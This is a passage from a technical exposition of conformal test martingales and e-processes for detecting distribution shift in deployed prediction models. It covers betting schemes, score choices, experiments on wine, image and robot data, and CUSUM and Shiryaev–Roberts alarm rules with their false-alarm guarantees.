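Conformal testing reduces the null hypothesis to a single distribution, even when P₀ is unknown. Vovk distinguishes the natural filtration, which contains all the observations so far, from the conformal filtration, which contains only the p-values so far. Because the p-values are independent and uniform under every IID distribution, a gambler who sees only the p-values bets against one known distribution. Forking that distribution with itself adds no new distributions to the null hypothesis.

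Suppose a gambler who sees only the p-values makes a bet that pays 4 times her stake if the next p-value is above 0.9 and 2/3 of her stake otherwise. If the error rate is 10% for the first 5,000 patients, wrong diagnoses have p-values in roughly the top tenth of the range. Just after the error rate jumps to 40%, about 40% of the p-values are above 0.9, and the bet is as profitable as if she knew both rates. A gambler who saw the raw records couldn't make this bet, because it would be very favourable if the true rate were 99% and the first 5,000 patients had few errors by chance. The gambler who sees only p-values can't identify such unlikely histories, and the bet is fair when averaged over all the histories that could have produced her p-values.

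*Conformal e-testing* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2020) shows what can happen when bets use more than the past p-values. When patient n arrives, the scheme computes a new payoff for each of the n observations and multiplies the wealth by the newest observation's payoff. The n payoffs average 1, and each observation's payoff doesn't depend on the order of the observations. Suppose a single error among n diagnoses pays n and the correct ones pay nothing, while every diagnosis pays 1 if there are no errors. If the classifier has a constant error rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that the first hundred diagnoses are all correct, in which case the first error multiplies the wealth by more than 100. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at least 99%. The average wealth is still 1 at any time the clinic fixes in advance, but Ville's inequality no longer holds.

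Forgetting also restricts when the gambler may stop. Suppose she doesn't bet on the first temperature error and then bets everything on the second being larger than the first, at a payoff of 2. A nurse who sees the first error cancels this bet if the error is above the usual median. When the bet goes ahead, the second error is larger with probability 3/4, so her expected wealth is 1.5. Averaged over both cases, her expected wealth is 1.25 instead of 1, even though nothing has changed. Ramdas and colleagues count this as a disadvantage of conformal testing, whose guarantee at a stopping time holds only if the stopping rule depends on the p-values alone. An alarm at a fixed level is not affected, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches that level.

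Vovk also asks whether the gambler could do as well by keeping all the data and reporting her smallest wealth across separate games. He proves that these games can always match a result obtained by forgetting if only the wealth at a fixed final time matters, but they can't always match the wealth at earlier steps too. Take two normally distributed measurements with variance 1 and an unknown mean. A bet of 1 that they differ by at most 1 can pay about 1.92, and it is fair whatever the mean is. After the first measurement is seen, the bet is worth about 1.31 if that measurement equals the mean and almost nothing if the mean is far away. The forgetful gambler still holds 1 at that point, and Vovk shows that no set of games on the raw data can match her wealth at both steps. For endless streams, his positive result requires that there be finitely many distributions and that an infinite sequence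 of data be enough to distinguish them with certainty.

### Playing against every error rate at once

The 2020 preprint of *Testing Randomness Online* described all known online methods for testing exchangeability as based on conformal martingales. That claim was out of date by the time the journal version appeared in 2021. In February 2021, Ramdas and colleagues posted a different method for sequences of zeros and ones, and by April Vovk was comparing the two approaches. The claim did not cover tests on a complete batch of data.

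The new method plays a separate game for each possible error rate p. Suppose the gambler suspects that right and wrong diagnoses strictly alternate, starting with a right one. Her wealth in the game for p is the probability of the record under alternation, divided by its probability under IID errors at rate p. She reports the smallest of these wealths, which comes from the p that makes the record most probable. If the diagnoses alternate as she suspects, she reports 64 after six patients and about 119 after seven.

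Her reported wealth is the smallest wealth across a set of fair games, which makes it an e-process, but it isn't a supermartingale. After one right and one wrong diagnosis, she reports 4. If the true error rate is 10%, the next diagnosis is right with probability 0.9, which would raise her wealth to 6.75, so her expected next wealth is about 6.1. Her expected wealth at any stopping time is still at most 1, because a 10% error rate produces this opening only 9% of the time. Unlike the supermartingale condition, the e-process condition doesn't have to hold separately after each history. The e-process condition carries over to mixtures of IID distributions but not to forks, so the wealth can grow after a shift.

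A clinic won't usually know what pattern to expect. Ramdas and colleagues therefore use a broad family of alternatives, Markov models, in which the chance of an error depends on whether the previous diagnosis was wrong. With k errors among n diagnoses, the reported wealth is

Rₙ = (weighted average probability of the record over all Markov models) / [(k/n)ᵏ × (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

Averaging over the models reduces the evidence by a factor of about n compared with knowing the best one in advance. This matters little if errors depend on the previous diagnosis, because the evidence then grows exponentially. Ramdas and colleagues applied the method to 4,404 days of rainfall records from north London and found overwhelming evidence that the sequence of wet and dry days isn't exchangeable.

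They also tried it on 10,000 independent binary observations whose probability of a 1 rose suddenly from 0.1 to 0.4 after the first 5,000. The wealth fell roughly as 1/n before the shift and then rose above 10²⁰. A Markov model can detect such a shift because the observations look dependent when the two halves are combined. A 1 probably comes from the second half, where 1s are more common, so the observation after a 1 is another 1 about 34% of the time, compared with 22% after a 0.

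On the same problem, a conformal test martingale in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (Vovk, 2021) reached a wealth of about 8 × 10¹⁹⁴ without being given the two rates or the time of the shift. The comparison favours conformal testing, since Vovk designed these bets for a sudden change and the rival method targets Markov dependence. His other figures indicate that keeping only the ranks loses little here. With full knowledge of the shift, the best conformal martingale reached about 10²⁵⁶, while a benchmark that used the raw data and took the smallest wealth over all IID distributions reached about 10²⁵⁹.

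The e-process lets the clinic look at the raw data and stop for any reason, but it can miss patterns that its alternatives don't describe. If the diagnoses alternate between two right and two wrong, a 1 is equally common after a 0 and after a 1, and the wealth goes to zero. Models with a longer memory would catch this pattern. Averaging can also reduce the wealth much more when observations can take many values. With ten possible values, the bound on the factor of this reduction rises from about n to about n⁴⁵, which is 10¹³⁵ after 1,000 observations. The method also can't directly handle temperature errors on a continuous scale.

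### Betting on the order within pairs

*Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (Saha and Ramdas, 2023) describes a method that works for continuous data too. The gambler sees all the earlier observations and then learns the values of the next two, but not their order. If the data are exchangeable, both orders are equally likely whatever the history, so she can bet on the order as if on a fair coin. If she gives the true order a probability of q, her wealth is multiplied by 2q. She doesn't bet if the two values are equal.

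Suppose she estimates from the earlier records that an error follows 70% of wrong diagnoses and 20% of right ones. The last diagnosis was wrong, and the next pair contains one wrong and one right. Wrong-then-right has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and right-then-wrong has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. She therefore gives the first order a probability of 0.21/(0.21 + 0.06), or about 78%. Her bet multiplies her wealth by about 1.56 if that order occurs and by about 0.44 if the other does.

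This game avoids the impossibility result because the gambler never bets on a single observation. It hides much less from her than a conformal monitor does, but she may stop only after a complete pair. Saha and Ramdas prove that her wealth grows exponentially whenever the data follow a Markov model in which each observation depends on the previous one, if every transition is possible. They also prove that the method has power for continuous data in which each value depends linearly on the one before. They knew of no comparable guarantee for conformal testing at the time, but Bhattacharyya and Ramdas have since bounded the detection delay of conformal monitors.

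Pairwise betting can detect clustered errors, but it is poorly suited to detecting a sudden shift in a sequence of independent observations. After the faulty thermometer arrives, both errors in every later pair come from the same new distribution, so the two orders are still equally likely. Only a pair that straddles the shift can give the gambler an advantage, and it can at most double her wealth. Her chance of ever reaching 100 is therefore no more than 2%, however large the fault.

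## Which errors should the monitor watch, and how should it bet?

The cap on false alarms holds for any score that treats calibration and live records alike, paired with any bet that averages 1 and depends only on earlier p-values. If the clinic used the last digit of each patient's record number as the score, the cap would still hold, but the monitor would never detect a faulty thermometer. How soon the wealth rises after a shift depends on both the score and the bet, and a good choice of one can't make up for a bad choice of the other.

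### Signed errors, absolute errors and distances

So far, the temperature monitor has used the absolute error. The signed error, which is the reading minus the prediction, also shows the direction. If the new thermometer reads a degree too high, every signed error rises by a degree and their p-values gather near 1. Absolute errors give a weaker signal because the shift makes some of them smaller. For example, a patient whose true temperature is a degree below the prediction now has an error of zero.

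Absolute errors can also be the better choice. Suppose the thermometer becomes erratic and reads too high as often as too low. The signed errors then produce equal numbers of p-values near 0 and near 1, so their average stays at 0.5. A bet such as 0.5 + p still pays 1 on average and loses money in the long run. The same bet works well on the absolute errors because they all grow.

A score can also ignore the outcome. The nearest-distance score, for example, is the distance from a patient's record to the most similar record in the training data. It is large for patients unlike any in that data, and the clinic can compute it the day the patient arrives, without waiting for the next morning's reading.

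The monitor can also measure the error against the model's own uncertainty. For a random forest, the score is the share of decision trees whose prediction is at or below the actual value. A forest typically has 100 trees, so a reading that exceeds the predictions of 95 of them scores 0.95.

### The Wine Quality experiment

Vovk and colleagues compared these scores on the Wine Quality data, which gives a quality rating and chemical measurements for each wine. They trained models on 1,000 white wines, calibrated the monitor on another 1,000 white wines and then switched to 1,000 red wines. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random selections. They bet using the Simple Jumper, a scheme that shifts its bets towards high or low p-values depending on which have been winning. The delays below are for the Ville rule, which raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100.

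| Score | Model | Median delay (red wines) | Middle half of the delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error | Neural network | 55 | 44–72 |
| Signed error | Random forest | 70 | 56–87 |
| Signed error | Nearest neighbour | 92 | 69–138 |
| Signed error | Support vector regression | 156 | 100–294 |
| Absolute error | Neural network | 88 | 62–143 |
| Absolute error | Nearest neighbour | 192 | 114–416 |
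| Absolute error | Random forest | 222 | 131–538 |
| Absolute error | Support vector regression | 720 | 300–no alarm |
| Share of trees at or below the outcome | Random forest | 199 | 133–375 |
| Nearest distance | None | 29 | 26–32 |

Two other alarm rules, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, gave similar delays. Using absolute errors instead of signed ones made the monitor slower for every model. With support vector regression, which fits a smooth curve and ignores small errors, at least a quarter of the runs on absolute errors raised no alarm over all 1,000 red wines. Signed errors worked better because the models mostly missed in one direction on red wines. The Simple Jumper bets only on high or low p-values, so it could not have gained capital from signed errors otherwise.

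The uncertainty score was slower than the signed error of the same forest. Vovk and colleagues do not explain why. One plausible reason is that the trees disagree more about unfamiliar wines, so a large error is less unusual relative to their spread. The score also can't rise any further once the outcome is above all 100 predictions, however large the error.

Vovk and colleagues point out that the evidence grew fastest for the neural network, the model whose accuracy suffered most from the switch to red wine. That is encouraging, but it rests on four models and one abrupt change. The evidence grew even faster with the nearest-distance score, which has nothing to do with accuracy.

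A monitor of prediction errors misses a change in the inputs, such as an influx of older patients, if the model handles it well enough that the distribution of errors stays the same. Vovk and colleagues consider this reasonable, since the model doesn't need retraining. The nearest-distance monitor would probably raise an alarm about such a change at once, but it would miss the faulty thermometer if the fault affected only the morning readings and not the records the model uses to predict. A clinic that wants to detect both changes can run both monitors with a threshold of 200 each, which keeps the total probability of a false alarm to at most 1%.

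### The best bet against a known shift

Suppose that after a shift the p-values are independent with density ρ, and that the gambler uses the same bet f for every patient. Her log-wealth is the sum of the logarithms of her payoffs, so by the law of large numbers it grows per patient by about

∫₀¹ ρ(p) log f(p) dp.

To find the bet that makes this as large as possible, compare f with ρ itself, which is also a permitted bet because a density averages 1 over the interval:

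∫₀¹ ρ(p) log ρ(p) dp − ∫₀¹ ρ(p) log f(p) dp = ∫₀¹ ρ(p) log (ρ(p)/f(p)) dp ≥ 0.

The last integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from f, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. It is zero only when they are the same. The best bet is therefore ρ, the density of the post-shift p-values, and its growth rate is the divergence of ρ from the uniform density. Any other bet f reduces the growth rate by the divergence of ρ from f.

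Suppose large errors become more common and the density is 2p. The best bet is then 2p, which increases her wealth by about 21% per patient and takes it from 1 to 100 in roughly 24 patients. The more cautious bet 0.5 + p gains 14% per patient and needs about 35. As long as nothing has changed, however, the bet 2p loses 26% per patient, while the cautious bet loses only about 4%.

The gambler maximises the average logarithm of her wealth to avoid bankruptcy. If she maximised her average wealth instead, she would stake everything on the p-values with the highest density and lose it all at the first error with any other p-value.

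The same calculation measures how much information a score loses. Suppose the signed temperature errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one degree, the thermometer starts adding one degree to each reading, and the reference set is very large. The best bet on signed errors then gains an average of 0.5 in log-wealth per patient, while the best bet on absolute errors gains about 0.16. Starting from 1, wealth reaches 100 after about 9 patients with signed errors and about 28 with absolute errors.

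Whatever the score, the information in the observations limits how fast wealth can grow. With a large reference set, the likelihood ratio, which is an observation's density after the shift divided by its density before, reaches this limit. The clinic would have to know both distributions to compute the ratio exactly, but an approximation can help considerably. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* tried one on normally distributed data whose mean rose by one standard deviation after 200 observations. It estimated the old mean from 200 training observations and averaged over plausible new means. It compared this approximation with a simpler score, the average distance to the seven nearest training observations. The thresholds allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm before the shift, and a CUSUM-type alarm rule kept the log-wealth from falling below zero.

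| Bet | Mean delay, likelihood-ratio score | Mean delay, nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 for the more unusual half of ranks, 0.5 for the rest | 13.2 | 31.3 |
| Density learned in advance from an example of a shift | 14.1 | 28.7 |
| Density estimated from the last 100 p-values | 30.1 | 54.1 |
| Average of power bets | 151.6 | 244.7 |

A classical detector given both distributions needed only 6.2 observations. The paper concludes that the density learned in advance is the most efficient bet. For this small shift, though, the crude two-level bet was slightly faster with the better score, and it required no example of a shift.

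### Power bets and estimated densities

The oldest bets for conformal monitoring are power bets. Counted from below, they have the form

f(p) = ε(1 − p)^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1.

With ε = 0.5, the bet pays 0.5 at p = 0, breaks even at p = 0.75, and pays 5 at p = 0.99. The payoff has no upper limit, whereas the bet 0.5 + p never pays more than 1.5. A few extreme errors can therefore greatly increase the gambler's capital. A smaller ε makes the bet more aggressive.

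A gambler who doesn't know which ε to choose can divide her starting money evenly among all values and let each account run separately. The total is still a test martingale, because an average of fair games is fair. The accounts with the best values of ε soon hold most of the money, so her total typically falls behind what she would have had using only the best value, by a factor that grows only about as fast as √n.

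The "average of power bets" in the table instead averages the payoffs anew for each patient, which produces one fixed bet that stays the same whatever the results. This bet pays more than 1 only for about the most unusual sixth of ranks, which helps explain the long delays.

Both versions make money only if p-values collect near 1. Fedorova and colleagues point out that p-values can collect near 0 instead if noise in the data decreases over time, because new observations then look more ordinary than old ones. They therefore proposed a plug-in martingale, which estimates the density of the p-values so far and uses the estimate as the next bet. The estimate adds up small bell curves, one centered on each past p-value. Because ordinary estimates like this are poor near 0 and 1, the method reflects each p-value in both endpoints before smoothing, then cuts the result back to the interval from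 0 to 1 and rescales it to average 1.

On the USPS digits, power bets with the starting money spread over all ε reached 2.0 × 10¹⁰, and the plug-in martingale reached 3.9 × 10⁸. The best power bet happened to resemble the true density, so the plug-in martingale's flexibility only added estimation error. The plug-in martingale did better on a dataset of 6,435 satellite images, where the density of the p-values had a second peak that no power bet could match. After the first 1,000 images, the power bets were at 0.013 and the plug-in martingale was at 3.74 × 10¹⁵. The power bets finished at 560 and the plug-in martingale at 1.8 × 10¹⁷.

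Fedorova and colleagues also prove that the plug-in martingale eventually grows at least as fast as one using any fixed, continuous, positive bet. The theorem assumes that the p-values settle into one long-run distribution with a positive continuous density, and that the estimate converges to it. These assumptions suit a stream whose p-values deviate from uniform in the same way throughout better than one that shifts suddenly. If 5,000 uniform p-values precede a shift, the new p-values make up only about 2% of the data behind the estimate after 100 more patients, so the bet is still almost flat. Using only the last 100 p-values makes the bet react sooner, but it also makes the estimate noisier and discards earlier evidence about which bets work.

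### Shifting money between simple bets

The Simple Jumper avoids density estimation. It divides the gambler's money among three accounts, which use the bets 1 + ε(p − 0.5) with ε = −1, 0 and 1. The first account bets on low p-values, the second doesn't bet, and the third bets on high ones. Each starts with a third of the money. For every new patient, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes 1% out of each account and divides the collected money equally among the three.
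2. It computes the p-value and multiplies each account by the payoff of its bet.
3. It adds up the accounts to obtain the wealth.

The first step doesn't change the total and the second is fair in each account, so the wealth is a test martingale. Suppose the first three p-values are all 0.9, which gives payoffs of 0.6, 1 and 1.4 in the three accounts each time. The wealth stays at 1.00 after the first patient, because the gains and losses cancel, then rises to 1.11 and 1.32 as money builds up in the third account. If p-values later turn low, the first account can grow to hold most of the wealth, because the redistribution always leaves it at least a third of 1% of the total.

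This readiness loses wealth when there is no shift. In simulations without any shift, Vovk and colleagues found a median wealth of 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ after a million observations, a loss of about 0.4% per observation. At that rate, the wealth would typically be around 0.02 after the 1,000 white calibration wines. Each observation can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, so reaching 100 would then take at least 22 red wines, even with the highest possible p-values. The nearest-distance score's median delay of 29 was therefore close to the minimum for this bet, and a more informative score could hardly have shortened it.

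In Vovk's binary experiment, where the error rate jumped from 10% to 40%, a scheme called Sleeper/Chooser reached a much larger final wealth than the Simple Jumper. All the money starts in a sleeping account that makes no bets. With each observation, 0.1% of the money still there moves in equal shares to 9,801 active accounts. Each active account makes a two-level bet with its own combination of a threshold a and a target b, both taken from 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99. The bet multiplies the account's money by b/a if the p-value is at most a and by (1 − b)/(1 − a) otherwise, which is the best bet if a fraction b of the p-values falls below a.

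After 5,000 observations without a shift, about 0.7% of the starting money is still unbet, while the Simple Jumper typically has a few billionths left. The active accounts can also bet far more aggressively once a shift comes. But money never moves between active accounts, so bets that suited the first shift may be useless against a second.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use a related family of two-level bets that can profit from any departure from uniformity, including the two-ended pattern that defeats straight-line bets. A bet with threshold a and stake θ pays 1 + θ(1 − a) for p-values up to a and 1 − θa above it, with θ between −½ and ½. If the p-values aren't uniform, the share of them up to some threshold a differs from a. Let δ be the largest such difference. They show that the difference is at least δ/2, in the same direction, over an interval of thresholds of length δ/4. A range of stakes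 of length δ/16 makes money at all of these thresholds. A gambler who spreads her money evenly over all thresholds and stakes therefore has at least δ²/64 of it on winning bets. For the density 2p, δ is 1/4 and this share is only about 0.1%, but the money on these bets grows exponentially.

### Adjusting one stake

Instead of keeping several accounts, the gambler can make the single bet 1 + γ(p − 0.5) and adjust the stake γ after each patient. Its sign sets the direction of the bet. The online Newton step is a standard rule for such adjustments. It first computes how much a slightly higher stake would have improved the last log-payoff:

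gₙ = (pₙ − 0.5) / (1 + γₙ(pₙ − 0.5)).

It then changes the stake by an amount proportional to gₙ / (1 + g₁² + … + gₙ²) and clips the result to the permitted range. The stake changes quickly at first and more slowly as the sum of squares grows.

*Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (Durand and Wintenberger, 2025) analyses this rule for a different null hypothesis, that a bounded quantity has mean zero at every step given the past. The quantity p − 0.5 satisfies this hypothesis when nothing has changed. For this quantity, the analysis allows γ to range from −1 to 1, which covers the three bets of the Simple Jumper. The paper measures the rule by its regret, which is the final log-wealth of the best constant stake, chosen with hindsight, minus the gambler's own. The regret grows only like log n, so in the long run she gains as much per patient as if she had known the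 best stake from the start.

If the post-shift p-values have an average of 0.5 + m, and v is the average of (p − 0.5)², their results guarantee that log-wealth grows in the long run by at least m²/(16v) per patient when m is small enough relative to v. The density 2p meets this condition, with m = 1/6 and v = 1/12. The guaranteed growth is then about 0.02, roughly a sixth of the 0.13 that the best permitted stake achieves, so the formula is more useful for showing what affects growth than for predicting delays. The analysis also shows that wealth still grows without limit when the deviation shrinks over time, if v stays constant and m falls off like n⁻ᵃ with a below ½.

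The rule's weakness for monitoring is that it adapts more slowly as its sum of squares grows. After 5,000 quiet patients the sum is over 400, so each new p-value barely changes the stake. The gambler has lost little money by then because her stake has stayed near zero, but she may need hundreds of patients to raise it. The Simple Jumper reacts quickly but loses money steadily while it waits for a change.

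### The Bayes–Kelly algorithm

If the clinic can describe the shift it expects, it can compute the best sequence of bets. Let Q be a probability distribution for the whole stream of observations under the alternative hypothesis. For example, if the thermometers might fail on some unknown day and then read between half a degree and two degrees too high, Q can be a mixture that assigns a probability to each day and each size of fault. The Bayes–Kelly algorithm keeps only the streams consistent with the p-values so far, weights them by Q, and uses the resulting density of the next p-value as its bet.

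Vovk proves that this martingale has the highest expected log-wealth under Q among all conformal test martingales with the same score. It is best at every time N, so the clinic needn't decide in advance how long to run it. Its expected log-wealth at time N is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between the joint distribution of all N p-values under Q and the uniform distribution.

In the binary experiment, a nearly equivalent bet built from the known rates multiplies the capital by 4 for the first wrong diagnosis after the shift, but by only 1.6 for one at the end of the data, 5,000 diagnoses later. By then a quarter of the reference set consists of errors, so another error is less surprising, and a fixed bet can't adjust for this.

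The result compares conformal martingales only with one another, and only for a score the clinic has already chosen. It also requires Q, which a clinic that fears unforeseen changes doesn't have. Even with Q, the calculation is often infeasible. It is efficient for binary data with a sudden shift or Markov dependence, but if the score comes from a deep neural network, the algorithm would have to work out the ranks for every stream that Q allows.

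For such cases Vovk suggests specifying an alternative for the p-values directly and making it broad enough to cover many patterns. The Simple Jumper can be read this way, as a bet that p-values lean high or low and occasionally change direction. Vovk leaves open how to choose the score and the bet together, but he notes that the aim of scoring has changed. Early researchers looked for scores that give strange observations extreme ranks, then bet only on those ranks. Bets that can profit from any pattern of p-values do much better on benchmark data, so he now recommends scores that capture the most relevant features of an observation, whether or not they make it look strange.

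### Learning the score from the stream

Scores are hard to design by hand for images, because the pixel-by-pixel distance between two photographs is a poor guide to whether they show the same kind of scene. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) criticise existing conformal monitors for this reason in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*. They add that nobody had optimised these monitors for detecting shifts, and that a score based on one model's errors misses any change that doesn't affect those errors. They work on robots, whose cameras can degrade gradually while the robot still completes its task.

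Their method trains a neural network to tell old data from new. Before deployment, they set aside a random part of the past data, divide the rest into an older and a more recent part, and train the network on these two parts to pick the more recent of two images. During deployment, the monitor pairs each new image with one from the set-aside data and shuffles the pair, and the network guesses which image is new. If nothing has changed, the guess is right with probability ½, however good the network is. A right guess multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The new image then joins the recent part, and the network trains on it before the next guess.

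Unlike in pairwise betting, one member of every pair predates the shift, so the advantage lasts.

The paper's proof of the cap on false alarms assumes only that the guesses are exchangeable and that each is right half the time, which isn't enough. If a single fair coin decided whether all the guesses were right or all wrong, both conditions would hold, yet half of all monitors would raise a false alarm. The cap does hold if each new image is compared with a set-aside image that the monitor hasn't used before, because both orders are then equally likely whatever happened earlier. If set-aside images recur, one that looks unusually old could produce a run of right guesses. In 300 simulated runs without a shift, the monitor raised two false alarms, which is within the 1% cap.

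The main experiment used a flight simulator in which an aircraft uses a camera to taxi along a runway. The past data were 639 morning and afternoon images, each from a separate run, and the test images came from the evening, in time order. Luo and colleagues compared their monitor with two versions of the nearest-distance monitor of Vovk and colleagues, one using raw pixels and the other using features extracted by a pre-trained network. All three monitors had a threshold of 100.

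| Monitor | Mean images until the alarm | Missed shifts (of 100 runs) | Mean time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.5 | 0 | 5:12 pm |
| Nearest distance, network features | 37.4 | 1 | 5:30 pm |
| Nearest distance, raw pixels | 161.2 | 34 | 7:25 pm |

An aircraft steered by a vision model trained on morning images consistently failed to stay on course after about 6:20 pm, so the first two monitors gave a warning in time and the third didn't. Each right guess multiplies the wealth by at most 1.46, so the wealth needs at least 13 images to reach 100. It took 14.5 images on average, which means that the network was almost always right from the first evening images, perhaps because it had already learned how the light changes between morning and afternoon. The maximum payoff is slightly below the Simple Jumper's 1.5, which suggests that the advantage came mainly from the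 score. Much of that advantage didn't depend on predicting recency, since network features alone cut the delay from 161 images to 37.

In a hardware test, a small robot floated across a granite table to a docking target, and the researchers added a white strip to the target after each attempt. The recency monitor raised an alarm at attempt 21, and the robot failed at attempt 30. Neither version of the nearest-distance monitor had raised an alarm by then.

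Results on standard image collections are more mixed. Luo and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, to CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, two sets of small photographs. Recency prediction was the fastest method for 13 kinds on CIFAR-100 and 9 on CIFAR-10. It clearly failed on JPEG compression, with a mean delay of 316 images on CIFAR-10 compared with 36 for nearest distance on network features. On the Wine Quality data, with only 11 measurements per wine, the learned score needed 16 red wines and the nearest distance needed 22, so a network gains little when a simple distance already works.

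The method suits data that arrive in separate episodes. Consecutive video frames resemble one another, so the monitor takes only one image from each run of the aircraft. Its warning is most useful when conditions change gradually over many episodes, because after a sudden, severe change the aircraft may crash before the monitor has collected 13 images.

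## When should the monitor raise an alarm, and what does the alarm guarantee?

A clinic that has chosen a score and a bet still needs a rule for when the wealth is high enough to raise an alarm. Ville's rule compares the wealth with its starting value. Two rules from industrial quality control compare it with its past values, so they still work after most of the wealth has been lost.

Let Wₙ be the wealth after n patients, with W₀ = 1, and suppose it never reaches zero. Each rule raises an alarm at the first n that meets its condition.

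- Ville: Wₙ ≥ c.
- CUSUM (short for cumulative sum): γₙ ≥ c, where γₙ is the largest of the ratios Wₙ/W₀, Wₙ/W₁, …, Wₙ/Wₙ₋₁.
- Shiryaev–Roberts: ψₙ ≥ c, where ψₙ = Wₙ/W₀ + Wₙ/W₁ + … + Wₙ/Wₙ₋₁.

The ratio Wₙ/Wᵢ is what one dollar put into the game after patient i would have become. CUSUM therefore tracks the value of the dollar with the best starting time. Vovk explains that the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the value of a portfolio that puts a new dollar into the game before every patient.

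In the earlier example with nine patients and a faulty thermometer, the wealth ended at 3.25 after a low of 0.83. The CUSUM statistic is then 3.25/0.83, or about 3.9, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is about 25.6. The Shiryaev–Roberts portfolio has taken in nine dollars by then, so its expected value is 9 if nothing has changed. The two statistics are therefore on different scales, and the same threshold c means something different for each rule.

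E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954, and Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts published the Shiryaev-Roberts rule separately in 1963 and 1966. In about January 1959, according to Shiryaev's account, which Vovk cites, Shiryaev and Andrei Kolmogorov gave up the idea of waiting for the wealth to reach a fixed level after talking to the radar pioneer Yurii Kobzarev. They turned to procedures that can raise repeated alarms, which Shiryaev called "the correct formulation of the problem".

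### Why the average run length is at least c

A new payoff multiplies every ratio in the Shiryaev–Roberts sum, including that of the dollar that has just entered. The sum therefore satisfies

ψₙ = (Wₙ/Wₙ₋₁) × (ψₙ₋₁ + 1), with ψ₀ = 0.

If nothing has changed, the payoff Wₙ/Wₙ₋₁ averages 1 whatever the earlier p-values were, so

E[ψₙ | p₁, …, pₙ₋₁] = ψₙ₋₁ + 1.

The statistic grows by 1 per patient on average, which makes ψₙ − n a martingale that starts at 0. Its expected value is still 0 if the clinic stops at the alarm time τ or at patient L, whichever comes first. Hence

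E[min(τ, L)] = E[ψ at time min(τ, L)] ≥ c · P(τ ≤ L).

The inequality holds because ψ is never negative and is at least c if the alarm has come by patient L. As L grows, the left side approaches E[τ], which is the ARL, and the right side approaches c · P(τ < ∞). The ARL is therefore at least c if a false alarm is certain to come eventually, and infinite otherwise.

The bound also holds for CUSUM. Its statistic γₙ is the largest of the positive numbers that ψₙ adds up, so γₙ can't reach c before ψₙ does. CUSUM's average time to an alarm is therefore at least as long.

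The same inequality also limits early false alarms. Its left side is at most L, so P(τ ≤ L) ≤ L/c, which is the limit that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas require of their detectors. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, extends it to monitoring periods whose length isn't known in advance. If the clinic will use the model until some stopping time σ, then

P(τ ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ]/c.

Suppose the clinic replaces the model when a new version arrives, after 5,000 patients on average. With c = 1,000,000, the probability of a false alarm before then is at most 0.5%. In conformal monitoring, σ may depend on the p-values so far or on events unrelated to the data, but not on the errors themselves. Ramdas also proves a converse, that every alarm rule obeying this inequality for all stopping times is equivalent to putting a threshold of c on some e-detector. An e-detector is a nonnegative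 process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected time elapsed. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an example.

A clinic that treats an alarm as false can start a new sum and keep monitoring. Vovk proves that if nothing ever changes, the number of alarms divided by the number of patients is at most 1/c in the long run, for both rules. This needs a separate proof, because an expected gap of c patients between alarms doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the kth gap is a single patient with probability 1 − 1/k², and (c − 1)k² + 1 patients otherwise. Every gap then has an expected length of c. But the probabilities 1/k² have a finite sum, so only finitely many gaps are long, and from some point on every patient sets off an alarm.

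When the distributions before and after the shift are both known, CUSUM applied to their likelihood ratio has the shortest worst-case average delay of any rule with the same ARL. Vovk does not claim this optimality for conformal monitors, because the null hypothesis includes so many distributions and the clinic specifies no alternative.

### How long an unchanged stream runs

If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and uniform whatever the data look like. The clinic can therefore study false alarms by running its bet on simulated uniform numbers, and the results hold for any model and any score. Vovk and colleagues did this 100,000 times for the Simple Jumper, the bet that moves money among three accounts.

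After a million observations, the median wealth was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, and half of the runs had a wealth between about 10⁻¹⁷³² and 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁸. If the data shifted at that point, the wealth in a median run would have to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁷²² before Ville's rule raised an alarm at 100.

Such numbers also cause trouble for software. The smallest positive number in ordinary double-precision arithmetic is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, and the Simple Jumper's wealth typically gets there shortly before the 200,000th observation. A program that computes ψₙ from the stored values of the wealth then gives wrong results. Vovk and colleagues avoid this with the recursion for ψₙ above and a matching one for CUSUM:

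γₙ = (Wₙ/Wₙ₋₁) × max(γₙ₋₁, 1), with γ₀ = 0.

Both statistics can be updated using only their previous value and the latest payoff. The Simple Jumper's accounts can still underflow, so Vovk and colleagues rescaled the wealth to 1 after every 10,000 observations, which doesn't affect later payoffs.

For the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with c = 1,000,000, the mean time to a false alarm was 1.125 million observations. The mean exceeded a million because the statistic usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. The median was 0.781 million. A quarter of the alarms came before 0.320 million observations and a quarter after 1.561 million. The standard deviation was 1.123 million, almost equal to the mean.

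These figures closely match an exponential distribution with the same mean, which would have a median of 0.780 million and quartiles of 0.324 and 1.560 million. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the expected wait for a false alarm is about the same for a monitor that has run for a million observations without one as for a monitor that started today.

This makes the rule a poor basis for scheduling retraining. Suppose the clinic wants an unchanged model to last about a year and sets c to the number of patients it sees in a year. If the distribution has the same shape at this smaller threshold, a quarter of unchanged models will need retraining within about four months, and another quarter will last more than a year and a half. Vovk and colleagues acknowledge that such variation may be a problem where retraining is complicated and has to be planned.

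### Variable and fixed retraining schedules

Vovk and colleagues propose two schedules, one for users who can retrain at any time and one for users who need a retraining date. Both start from a target lifespan of C observations. The developers train the model used for patients on all the training data. For monitoring, they split the same data into three parts, or folds, and run one martingale for each held-out fold, as in the experiment with white and red wines.

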